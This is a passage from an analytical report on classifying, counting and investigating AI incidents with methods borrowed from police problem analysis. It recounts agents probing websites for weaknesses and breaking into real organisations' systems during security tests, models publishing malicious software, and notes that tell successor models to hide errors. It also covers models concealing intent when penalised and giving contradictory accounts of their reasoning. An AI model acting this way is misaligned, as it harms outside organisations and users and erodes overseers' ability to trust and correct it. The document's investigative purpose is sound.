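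The community criterion requires that at least some members of the public experience the events, and businesses and government agencies count as members of the public. A strict reading would exclude the notes in which GPT-5.6 Sol told its successors to hide mistakes, because those appeared in training. A developer has good reason to include such cases, since the model in training is about to become the product.

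Harm covers loss, injury and serious distress, and the conduct that causes it may be legal. Clarke and Eck give the example of noise from a lawful business that keeps the neighbours awake. This criterion suits AI well, because an assistant with full permission over a drive can still lose the contracts a firm stores there. But it excludes events that hurt nobody, and a developer also wants to track near misses and harmless breaches of permission.

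Expectation means that someone outside the police expects the police to act. Analysts need evidence of this, such as calls or press reports. For a developer, the evidence could be complaints, contracts, laws or its own published rules. This criterion fits developers least well. If an agent probes a library's website for weaknesses, for example, the library's staff see odd traffic but may not know which company to complain to.

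Clarke and Eck define a problem in terms of events, so naming a condition or a place is not enough to describe one. Bored teenagers are not a problem in this sense, because being bored is not an event and harms nobody. "The model is deceptive" also names a condition, whereas "the model leaves a note telling its successor to hide an error" describes an event that an engineer can count. A neighbourhood with a bad reputation usually contains several problems, and police who treat it as one make a good response harder to find. "Trouble with the new model" is similarly broad, because it covers everything reported since launch.

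The recurrence criterion normally excludes a single event, however serious, unless there is a reasonable prospect of another like it. Police have to estimate that prospect, but a developer can measure it by replaying the incident, so one break-in may be enough to open a problem. Clarke and Eck distinguish acute trouble, which appears suddenly and may fade without help, from chronic trouble, which continues until somebody acts. A burst of incidents after a release could be either, and they advise investigating early because some acute trouble becomes chronic.

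Similarity is the hardest to apply. The events might share an offender, a type of victim, a type of place, a weapon or a set of circumstances. As with Goldstein's example of arson, a legal label such as "vehicle theft" isn't enough, but thieves taking suburban minivans to run as unlicensed taxis in the inner city are a usable pattern. AI incidents can't be grouped simply by treating the model as the shared offender, because every incident within one release would count as similar and no incident after the next release would match an earlier one.

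### What a release does to a category

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured early on how much a service can change while its name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they put identical questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. In one task they gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step and say whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

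A developer who counted all of GPT-4's wrong answers about prime numbers as one problem would have seen it triple in three months, from 160 to 489, but the way the model failed had also changed. In March, the reasoning in eight answers that the researchers read was mostly sound, and the errors were slips in arithmetic, such as deciding that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. In June, the model ignored the instruction to reason, replied in about four characters on average, and called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite (not prime). Always answering "composite" scores 50 percent on a set that is half prime. GPT-3.5 had a third fault in March, when it tended to answer "No" first and then reason its way to the opposite conclusion.

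A calculator might have fixed the mistakes GPT-4 made in March, but it would have done little for a model that answered without working anything out. A fix can also stop working from one release to the next. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in March but only 0.1 in June, so a customer who had added that instruction as a fix would have lost nearly all of the benefit without changing anything.

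The study used short questions with the randomness turned down, conditions very different from those of an agent working for ten hours. Measurements from 2026 show large changes in agents too. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of its models' break-ins, newer models acted harmfully in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's monitoring detected instructions to conceal in a much smaller share of summaries from GPT-6 Astra's training than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Outsiders took the 2023 measurements across several tasks, whereas the 2026 figures come from the developers and each covers one behaviour that the company already knew about, so they can't show whether some other behaviour became more common.

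Most releases also change several things at once. Suppose the June release of the office assistant has a new model, rewritten instructions and a new file-search tool, and deletions halve. There are eight possible combinations of the old and new versions, but customers have used only two, everything old and everything new. To learn which change mattered, the company would have to run some of the other six. It can't assume that the new model was responsible, because a model's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. When Anthropic added signs that an attack was unauthorised, the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked significantly less often.

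Comparing versions becomes even harder for customers and outside researchers when a developer withdraws one, because they usually can't keep a retired model to test. Chen, Zaharia and Zou published their prompts and both versions' responses, so anyone can ask a newer model the same questions and compare the answers. But testing a new explanation of how the March version behaved requires access to that version.

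Finally, a category can stop being informative as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that sorts incidents by the technology involved. If it was designed before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most current incidents would land under "other". Adding categories fixes this, but the new counts can't be compared with those from earlier years. The risk classification that the MIT AI Risk Repository maintains had 23 subdomains in an account from April 2025 and 24 in Sidhu and colleagues' account a year later. The office assistant's "deleted files" category could become uninformative in the same way. If a new release moves unwanted files to a hidden archive instead of deleting them, the count could drop to zero while users still can't find their contracts.

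One remedy is to reclassify the old incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to assign every report in the AI Incident Database to the categories of a chosen scheme, and can redo the whole archive when the scheme changes. Spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points, and Mylius calls the resulting trends illustrative. The tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so the classifier also changes with each release. Unless somebody reclassifies the whole archive with a single version, an apparent trend in incidents may be a change in the classifier.

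### Six incidents, sorted four ways

Some of the best evidence of recurrence in 2026 came from outside the companies. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched the records of urlquery.net, a public website-scanning service, for traces of AI agents. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the laboratory found three occasions between 25 May and 21 June on which agents with ordinary data-retrieval tasks began looking for security weaknesses after the normal way of getting the data failed. The targets were a university's digital library, the public data service Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the Australian case, the agent started probing minutes after a security filter blocked its download, then fetched the same public file from another of the institute's servers. None of the attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded.

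Transluce tied two of the three cases to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. It also found the same escalation as early as 6 March. It judged the evidence consistent with agents learning the habit across training runs, but not proof of it. If the agents did learn it that way, the three cases share a cause; otherwise, several agents may have responded alike to the same obstacle.

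The table sorts Transluce's cases, as one entry, with five other incidents. The causes are the leading explanations, and some are weak.

| Incident | Harm | Suspected cause | Model | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposed key:** an agent uses an access key that someone left in public code, still can't get the earnings data and invents nine figures | Outsider's access misused; user misled | Grading that rewarded false answers | OpenAI model in training | Data missing or blocked |
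| **Data-site probing:** Transluce's three cases | Outsiders' systems targeted | Unknown; perhaps learned in training | Two of three cases tied to OpenAI's agents | Data missing or blocked |
| **Malicious package:** a model in a security exercise publishes harmful software, which 15 machines install | Outsiders' systems entered | Internet left open by mistake; limits not stated | Claude Mythos 5 | Security exercise with live internet |
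| **UK tests:** agents take 19 unsanctioned actions, including inventing identities to get malicious code approved | Outsiders deceived or targeted | Unclear limits and faulty prompts, in part | Mostly Claude Mythos 5, some GPT-5.6 Sol | Security exercise with live internet |
| **Hidden mistakes:** notes tell a successor to conceal errors | User misled | Grading that rewarded false answers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Data missing or faulty |
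| **Shared workbook:** agents put a user's file on a public site | File exposed | No working way to share files | OpenAI model in training | Agents can't open each other's files |

Sorting by harm groups the malicious package, the UK tests and the probing, because all three targeted outsiders. The exposed key belongs both with them and with the hidden mistakes, because the agent misused somebody's access and misled its user. This grouping helps a company decide whom to notify and what to deal with first. It is a poor guide to prevention, because an agent that can't download a public file probably needs a different remedy from one that believes it is in a hacking contest.

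Sorting by cause gives four groups: the exposed key and the hidden mistakes, the malicious package and the UK tests, the workbook alone, and the probing alone. This would be the most useful arrangement if the causes were known, since one fix could deal with a whole group. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated their confidence in the explanation low for the exposed key and the workbook and medium for the other four. Within about six weeks, Anthropic revised its account of why its models broke into real systems. A company that files incidents by cause has to refile them whenever its explanation changes, and may lose track of the trend while doing so.

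Sorting by model splits the 19 actions in the UK tests into two groups. Seventeen join the malicious package under Mythos 5, and two join the hidden mistakes under GPT-5.6 Sol. The other three incidents can't be sorted precisely because Lemieux and Abouzeid's record does not identify the versions. Sorting this way helps with containment because the developer can see which release to restrict. However, sharing a model doesn't make incidents one problem. Each group stops growing when the company withdraws its model, even if later models do the same things.

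Sorting by situation groups the exposed key, the probing and the hidden mistakes, because in each an agent lacked data it needed. The two security exercises form another group, and the workbook is in a group of its own. Because the descriptions don't mention a model, a developer can put a new release in the same situation and check whether it behaves the same way. They also make repeats easier to recognise. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents searching the web for exposed keys and using them to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site. A developer can match that case to the exposed key without knowing which model was involved.

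The malicious package and the UK tests stay at least largely together under all four arrangements, which is some reason to treat them as one problem. The evidence is not strong, because the columns overlap. The way the evaluators set up the exercises appears under both cause and situation.

Grouping incidents by situation has its own weakness, because an analyst can describe a situation as broadly as they like. Lemieux and Abouzeid observe that in each of the large cases an agent had a goal, found the approved route blocked, and substituted its own. That description can be stretched slightly to fit all six incidents in the table. An engineer would learn almost nothing about what to change from a problem defined that broadly. The description also isn't fully accurate, since some agents in the UK tests behaved the same way when their instructions were correct.

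To keep descriptions narrow, the police manual has analysts place each problem in a grid of eleven environments and six kinds of behaviour (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *Step 15*). Drug sales on a street corner and shootings between the dealers happen in the same environment and involve some of the same people, but they fall in different cells and need different responses. An analyst may use several cells when a case needs them, though this makes the description less precise.

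Applied to the six incidents, the grid would split up the three that arose from missing data. Using somebody else's key and probing a website are both ways of getting data without permission, so they might stay together as one problem. Concealing an error from the user is a different kind of behaviour, even though a missing number triggered it. The exposed-key case would appear under both problems, for the key and for the nine invented figures. Lemieux and Abouzeid also list this case twice in their classification of 18 incidents, under crossing a boundary and under fabrication.

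A developer should therefore define a problem by situation and behaviour together. The developer can also record the harm, suspected cause and model for each incident, and sort incidents by these details when a question requires it.

### One incident or many

People who agree on how to group incidents can still disagree about how many incidents each group contains. The UK tests involved 19 actions, but the AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page lists them as a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open question whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments.

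The German wiki that agents took over in the spring of 2026 is harder to count. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used it to trade answers on a timed test. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, dates the first posts to 24 May and counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Activity stopped on 22 June and briefly resumed on 1 July with a different topic. A register could list this as one incident, two because of the gap, or thousands.

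Researchers later told Fortune that agents had been active on 12 more websites, both before and after the period in the first report. Willison noticed that edits to a Wikipedia test page had begun on 12 May, a day after the first test edits on another wiki, and guessed that the same swarm or a similar one was responsible. If he is right, several incidents become one. Investigators also have to choose which events to include. The METR and Redwood Research staff who examined the attack on Hugging Face concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. There is no natural boundary between incidents. The agents' message board returned a few days after OpenAI wiped it, which could be a second incident or part of the first.

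Lemieux and Abouzeid use four units: the behavioural event (one action), the run (one execution of a task), the incident, and the complex (a set of incidents that share an organisation, an environment and a period). They treat the incidents in a complex as related observations rather than independent repeats. This matters when a company wants to know how often something happens. Seven hundred agents that read the same message board did not decide independently, so seeing the behaviour on a second board in another month would be better evidence that it recurs than seeing it in one more agent on the first.

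A developer can keep all of these counts, but it needs to choose one for measuring change. The run, or the session for a product in use, is usually the best choice because the developer can also count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 8 percent of runs had at least one. The number of actions is harder to convert into a rate because one run can contain several. A developer that counted actions might see its total fall after a release only because agents gave up sooner after their first forbidden step.

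The broadest unit is useful for other purposes, such as finding out how many organisations have had such an event. If a public database entered every action separately, a single test would fill it with entries, and readers could learn little about the number of organisations from the total. But counting each episode once would make a company whose agents misbehaved in one enormous swarm look better than a company with three small, unconnected cases.

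### Counts without exposure

An incident count is a poor measure of risk without the exposure, meaning the number of runs, sessions or users in which an incident could have occurred. If an assistant's deletions double while clean-up requests triple, the risk per request has fallen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests how much can be learned from a public database without knowing the exposure.

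Abraham and colleagues borrowed their approach from disease surveillance, where officials have to act on incomplete reports. They placed each kind of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", rather than trying to estimate an exact risk. To check the method, they chose a field with a reliable record, self-driving cars in California, where companies testing cars must report every collision within ten days and the miles they drive every year. They then applied the same rules, month by month, to these mandatory reports and to the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the news media.

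The two records gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of the 85 months they shared. Chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so the database was almost useless for telling which phase a given month was in. Part of the gap arose because the database contained no self-driving incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the mandatory record had at least one collision every month, so those months could never match. The phases agreed in 13 of the other 39 months. The comparison covered only the label on each month, so it doesn't show that individual reports in the database are wrong.

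Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of incidents by miles driven. The raw count was flat, while the rate per million miles trended downward. They take this as a sign that growth in driving, not growing danger, explains the number of incidents. But the downward trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the rate may not have fallen at all. The safer conclusion is that a count and a rate can follow different trends, and that detecting the difference requires mileage data.

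The researchers had more success when they read the reports themselves, using what they knew of the industry. From the places and companies named, they identified three turning points: the arrival of Waymo's cars, the expansion of its rival Cruise, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of the three matched important shifts in the data. The researchers reasoned that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents should mostly follow the miles driven. That may be fair for cars, but language models can get much worse at a task between releases, as GPT-4 did with prime numbers. An expert reading a list of chatbot incidents therefore couldn't assume that a jump came from heavier use.

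A developer is much better placed than a public database to calculate an incident rate, because it holds the logs and can count sessions. But it should count only the sessions in which the failure could have occurred. For the vanishing files, those are clean-up requests on nearly full drives. Dividing by all sessions would make the assistant look safer every time the company added a popular feature unrelated to files. Few developers publish even a rate per session. In Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection, only the UK AISI report gives outsiders enough information to work out a rate.

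### A record that outlives a release

For the office assistant, a problem record that is still useful after the next release might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the vanishing files |
|---|---|
| Situation | A user with a nearly full drive asks for more space, and the files that the assistant may delete are too few |
| Behaviour | The assistant makes files outside the permitted folder unavailable, by any method |
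| Harm | Thirty customers lost files, some of them contracts; users cancelled further deletions in time |
| Exposure | Clean-up requests on nearly full drives, counted for each release |
| Versions affected | For each release, the model, instructions, tools and safeguards, with the result "found", "tested and not found" or "not tested" |
| Rerunnable test | Fifty recorded drives and requests, a rule for scoring each run, and the saved output of every release |

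The behaviour is described by its result, so a release that overwrites files or hides them in an archive still counts. The situation is described without mentioning the model, and specifically enough for an engineer to build it, unlike "the approved route is blocked". The cause has no field because it may differ between releases, as it did for the prime numbers. The company can instead attach its current explanation to each version and note how sure it is. For example, one classification scheme that Sidhu and colleagues review labels each suspected cause "known" or "potential".

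The version field has to separate "tested and not found" from "not tested", because a blank could be mistaken for the former. It also has to list more than the model name, since a change of instructions alone is a release. Official forms cover parts of this. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft template includes a product's identification number and software versions, which help identify the release involved. The OECD's framework gives more weight to how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted, which comes closer to describing the situation. A developer that fills in only the European form will know which version failed but may find it hard to recognise the same failure in the next one.

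The test keeps the other fields usable after a model has gone. If the company saved the drives, the requests and the scoring rule, it can run the test on every new release before launch and learn within hours whether the behaviour has returned. It should also save the outputs, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did, because a later analyst may want to score them by a different rule. If a language model does the scoring, the company should keep using the same version or rescore the old outputs with the new one. The test covers only recorded situations, so a release can pass it and still lose files in a new way. The company therefore has to continue ordinary scanning.

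Sometimes the company will find that it defined a problem badly and has to split it or merge it with another. When the international classification of causes of death changes, health statisticians code a sample of deaths under both versions to measure how much of a shift comes from the new definitions. A developer can do the same with one month of incidents. If that month has 30 incidents under "deleted files" and 42 under the wider "files made unavailable", the company knows that the new definition accounts for the 12 extra incidents, and won't conclude that the assistant got worse.

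## Analysing why an incident happened

The problem record for the vanishing files does not identify the cause. Analysis is needed to find it, because a developer that doesn't know the cause can only guess at a fix.

### Rebuilding the event

A timeline lists what the agent did and what else happened in the same period, such as releases, settings changes and tool failures. It should record when each event happened separately from when somebody noticed it. Suppose the company behind the office assistant changed its standing instructions on 2 March, the first contract disappeared on 3 March, and the first complaint arrived on 19 March. Investigators who work backwards from the complaint would look for a change in mid-March and miss the one on 2 March. That change is still only a possible cause, since many customers' drives may also have filled up that week.

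Developers need to keep logs long enough for investigators to use them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. Under a 30-day rule, the record of 3 March would be deleted on 2 April, two weeks after the first complaint. The investigators therefore need to suspend routine deletion for the case before they do anything else.

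They also need the exact model version, the other versions listed in the problem record, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. If any of these is missing, a rerun tests a different system.

The next step is to list possible causes, including mundane ones. The model may have ignored the folder limit, the delete tool may have received the wrong folder name, or the customer's backup program may have moved the files. The investigators can then note what evidence they would expect to find if each cause were the real one. For example, if the backup program moved the files, the assistant's log will contain no command to delete them.

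The investigators can then replay the event. Suppose, as before, that the assistant deletes the contracts in 40 of 1,000 replays. If they remove only a line telling it to finish tasks without asking questions, and the deletions drop to 5, that line contributed to the incident. A drop to 33 would be weak evidence, because two batches of 1,000 runs with the same underlying rate often differ by that much by chance.

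Changing one factor at a time can mislead investigators, because some causes work only in combination. If the assistant deletes contracts only when the drive is nearly full and its instructions discourage questions, removing either condition nearly stops the deletions, so each seems to be the whole cause. Conversely, if a faulty delete tool and a badly worded instruction would each cause the deletions alone, fixing only one barely reduces them, and investigators may wrongly rule it out. Testing combinations avoids both problems, but five suspected factors, each present or absent, give 32 combinations.

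### Three kinds of cause and the records they need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan based their approach to possible causes on accident investigation. Aviation investigators trace a crash back from the pilot's error to conditions in the cockpit, supervision and the airline's practices. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar chain for AI agents, with three kinds of factor. The table shows how these factors apply to the office assistant.

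| Factor | What it covers | A possible cause of the vanishing files | Records that would help show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, standing instructions, and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its users and tools) | Training rewarded the model for freeing space, whichever files it deleted | The standing instructions, logs from the scaffolding, system documentation, and a log of changes for each version |
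| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available in that session | The user asked for more space than the permitted folder could free | The user's request, the material the model read, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model took signed contracts for duplicates | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

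Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws that an observer can see in an agent's output, without implying that the agent has a humanlike mind. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two kinds of factor. An investigator who stops at "the model took the contracts for duplicates" has not explained why the model made that error.

System factors can be hard to identify, even for the developer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected the combined effect of several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Testing each change separately could therefore have missed the problem.

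Outsiders usually lack the records to analyse an incident this deeply. Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed and that the malicious text had come from an email, but not whether the model had mistaken it for a trusted request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures would need different fixes, and choosing between them requires the logs and the model's reasoning.

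The categories also overlap. For example, the reward signal used in training is part of the system, but it also expresses the task. Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever label points to a useful correction. They don't claim that their list is complete. Their own case relies on public information, so it does little to test how well the scheme works with full records.

### Who was in a position to stop it

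Lemieux and Abouzeid instead ask who could have stopped the agent. They start from routine activity theory, which the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979. According to the theory, a crime occurs when a likely offender and a suitable target come together without a capable guardian to protect the target. Later criminologists added the handler, who has influence over the offender, as a parent has over a teenager, and the place manager, who runs the setting, as a landlord runs an apartment block. Police analysts often draw the result as a triangle.

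For an AI incident, the handler is whoever instructs and monitors the agent, usually the developer. The guardian is whoever secures the system that the agent might enter. The place manager controls the environment in which the agent runs or a service that it passes through. For the office assistant, the handler is the company that sells it. The customer's administrator is the place manager because she sets the permissions on the shared drive, and she is also the guardian if she runs the backups. Much of the appeal of applying the theory to machines is that nobody has to decide what the assistant wanted.

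Applying the theory to the 2026 cases, Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that different positions failed in different cases. Place management failed twice before Anthropic's break-ins, when the firm that built the security exercises did not seal them off from the internet and a public software registry accepted the malicious package. In the UK AISI tests, the institute had weakened the handler by deliberately switching off some of the developers' safeguards, but the guardians still worked. A volunteer who maintained a software project refused the malicious code, and a member of the public ran it only in a sealed environment. Hugging Face had a guardian but not a capable one, because the company's security software detected the signals and failed to alert the team on duty.

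These descriptions are useful but weak evidence of cause. Whenever harm occurs, somebody in one of the three positions failed to prevent it, so an analyst who looks for a missing controller will nearly always find one. To show that the missing controller mattered, the analyst would need comparable cases in which the same control was missing and nothing happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that they have none. Somebody noticed and chose to disclose each of their cases, and they claim only that the incidents fit the pattern the theory describes. Technical explanations, such as a faulty test setup or unclear authorisation, fit much of the same evidence.

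The triangle helps most when several organisations are involved, because it gives an investigator a list of people to question. But being able to prevent an incident doesn't make someone responsible for it. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that a victim who could have blocked an agent did not necessarily have a duty to do so.

### Three faults that hid one another

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an incident caused entirely by faults in the infrastructure around the model. Early in August 2025, some users complained that answers from Claude, the company's AI model, had become worse. The complaints seemed like the usual ones until late in the month, when they became frequent enough that the company investigated and found three faults.

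- **The routing fault.** From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to the way they spread traffic across servers, and by the worst hour, on 31 August, the share had reached 16 percent.
- **The character fault.** On 25 August, the company deployed a wrong setting to some servers. Models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
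- **The sampling fault.** A model chooses each piece of text from a list of probable candidates. New code for making that choice, also from late August, sometimes caused the best candidate to disappear from the list.

Even a careful timeline can leave a date slightly uncertain. Anthropic dates the release of the new sampling code to 25 August in one passage and apparently to 26 August in another.

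The faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Follow-up questions usually went to the same server as the original request, so the routing fault gave some people a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Engineers fixed the character fault on 2 September, but the routing fault continued until they began releasing a fix on 4 September. Anyone who treated all the Sonnet 4 complaints as one problem could have concluded on 3 September that the first fix had failed, although it had removed one of the causes.

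A workaround had also hidden the sampling fault. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the most probable candidate sometimes disappeared. In August 2025 they traced the symptom to a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, corrected it and removed the workaround. The mismatch was a real cause, but they were wrong to treat it as the only one. The workaround had been masking a separate error in a shortcut for finding the most probable candidates, and removing it exposed that error.

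Reruns were of limited help at first because the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault changed depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers eventually isolated it in a short program that gave correct results on one kind of processor and wrong results on another. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3 it relied on user reports that fitted the fault, and for Sonnet 4 it couldn't reproduce the fault but reversed the change as a precaution. An entry in the company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), at 18:30 UTC on 12 September added Opus 3 to the models that one of the faults had affected. Ten minutes later the company announced that it had identified the root causes, so it could be confident about them while still finding out how far the faults had spread.

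For most of August, the company had not linked the complaints to its own changes. Its tests did not capture the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, because the change was routine. Ezell and colleagues' advice to keep a log of every change applies here, although their four headings for system factors don't include the hardware and software that run a model.

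### Four break-ins and a revised explanation

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour, and halted its cyber evaluations on the day the search began. It found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find hidden information in the systems of a fictional company. The prompt didn't limit where the model could look. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

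Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) Its main reasons were that the models had mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise, and that the newest model had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

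Anthropic then revised its explanation twice. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it was describing a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. On 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment that kept both faults but called them "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The assessment also covered a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into an outside organisation's system.

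Most of the new evidence came from reruns of the first three incidents. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just read, and let the model continue from there many times. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and starting point | What the researchers changed | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, after it found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target | Nothing | It acted against the company's site in about 69% |
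| | Added a record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| | Added a notice that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | Added an explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the malicious package | Nothing | It acted outside the test environment in about 45% |
| | Added signs that the internet was real | Still about 45%, although it now noted in 88% of reruns that the target might be real, up from 11% |
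| Internal research model, at the point where it had originally stopped | Nothing | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | 0% |
| | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | 100% |

For Opus 4.7, the reruns support the model's own account. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. In the reruns, more proof that the company was real made no difference, but a sign that the attack was unauthorised sharply reduced attacks. The model questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5 percent of replays of key moments.

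Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. If believing this had been the main reason for its behaviour, it should have taken fewer harmful actions when there were signs that the systems were real, but it did not. Researchers also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model could read the evidence correctly but that its earlier steps had biased it.

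Alternatively, a model that writes that a target might be real may still consider a simulation more likely, and change course only when its doubt becomes strong enough. In a further test, researchers inserted one line stating that the system was on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Assuming it was in a simulation may therefore have contributed to the model's behaviour. Either way, the model carried on when it had good reason to stop, which is what Anthropic means by recklessness.

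The length of the task may be part of the explanation. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the named systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90 percent of reruns, but in 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. The task's length also makes the other results harder to interpret, because most reruns began late in a transcript that already contained hours of attack. Anthropic notes that some of the misbehaviour may simply be a continuation of what came before.

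In July, Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped by itself. That finding looked less hopeful when researchers replayed the moment and the model stopped in only about one run in eighteen. It might still have stopped later. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions about two times in three (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). If its decisions depended heavily on one another, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

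The clearest evidence that the test's design contributed also came from this model. Its target had shut down automatically partway through the task. When researchers reran the test with an added instruction allowing the model to end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of finding the target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up and couldn't, so the lack of a working way to end the task plausibly contributed to two of the four incidents.

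Anthropic also built new tests with a simulated internet and exercises that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because each model faced the same scenarios, the comparison is good evidence that the choice of model matters. It is weaker evidence of how the models would behave on real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in these tests. The improvement was also uneven. In a replay of the incident involving the internal research model, Opus 5 held back less often than that model had.

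Anthropic looked through its training data and found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning. The biased reasoning did appear during training, but it did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that the training tasks directly rewarded it. In a separate test, adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement in the newer models.

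The July explanation was therefore incomplete, but not entirely wrong. Anthropic still believes, very likely correctly, that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been sealed off. The open connection explains how the models could reach real organisations, but not why they acted as they did once there. Investigators can't tell from the four incidents how much the connection raised the risk, because it was open in all of them. The original search of 141,006 runs doesn't provide a comparison either. The model could have obtained internet access in all of those runs, and a run in which it never found the connection is little evidence of its restraint.

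### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, known as the chain of thought, is often the most informative record an investigator has. It can show what the model had noticed, which options it compared and where it went wrong. It can't settle why the model acted, because the process that chose the action may have differed from the written reasoning. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat the reasoning as an account that needs checking, like a suspect's statement.

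Anthropic had already given reason for caution before the incidents came to light, reporting in the test results published with Mythos 5 in June 2026 that the model's awareness of being tested was "not always verbalized". Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it intends. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to hide the intention while continuing to misbehave.

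During the investigation, Mythos 5's answers also varied with how researchers questioned it. Its answers acknowledged possible real-world harm 13 percent of the time under ordinary questioning and 27 percent of the time when researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgement in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. As Anthropic points out, contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. The contradictions don't prove deliberate deception, however, and the researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

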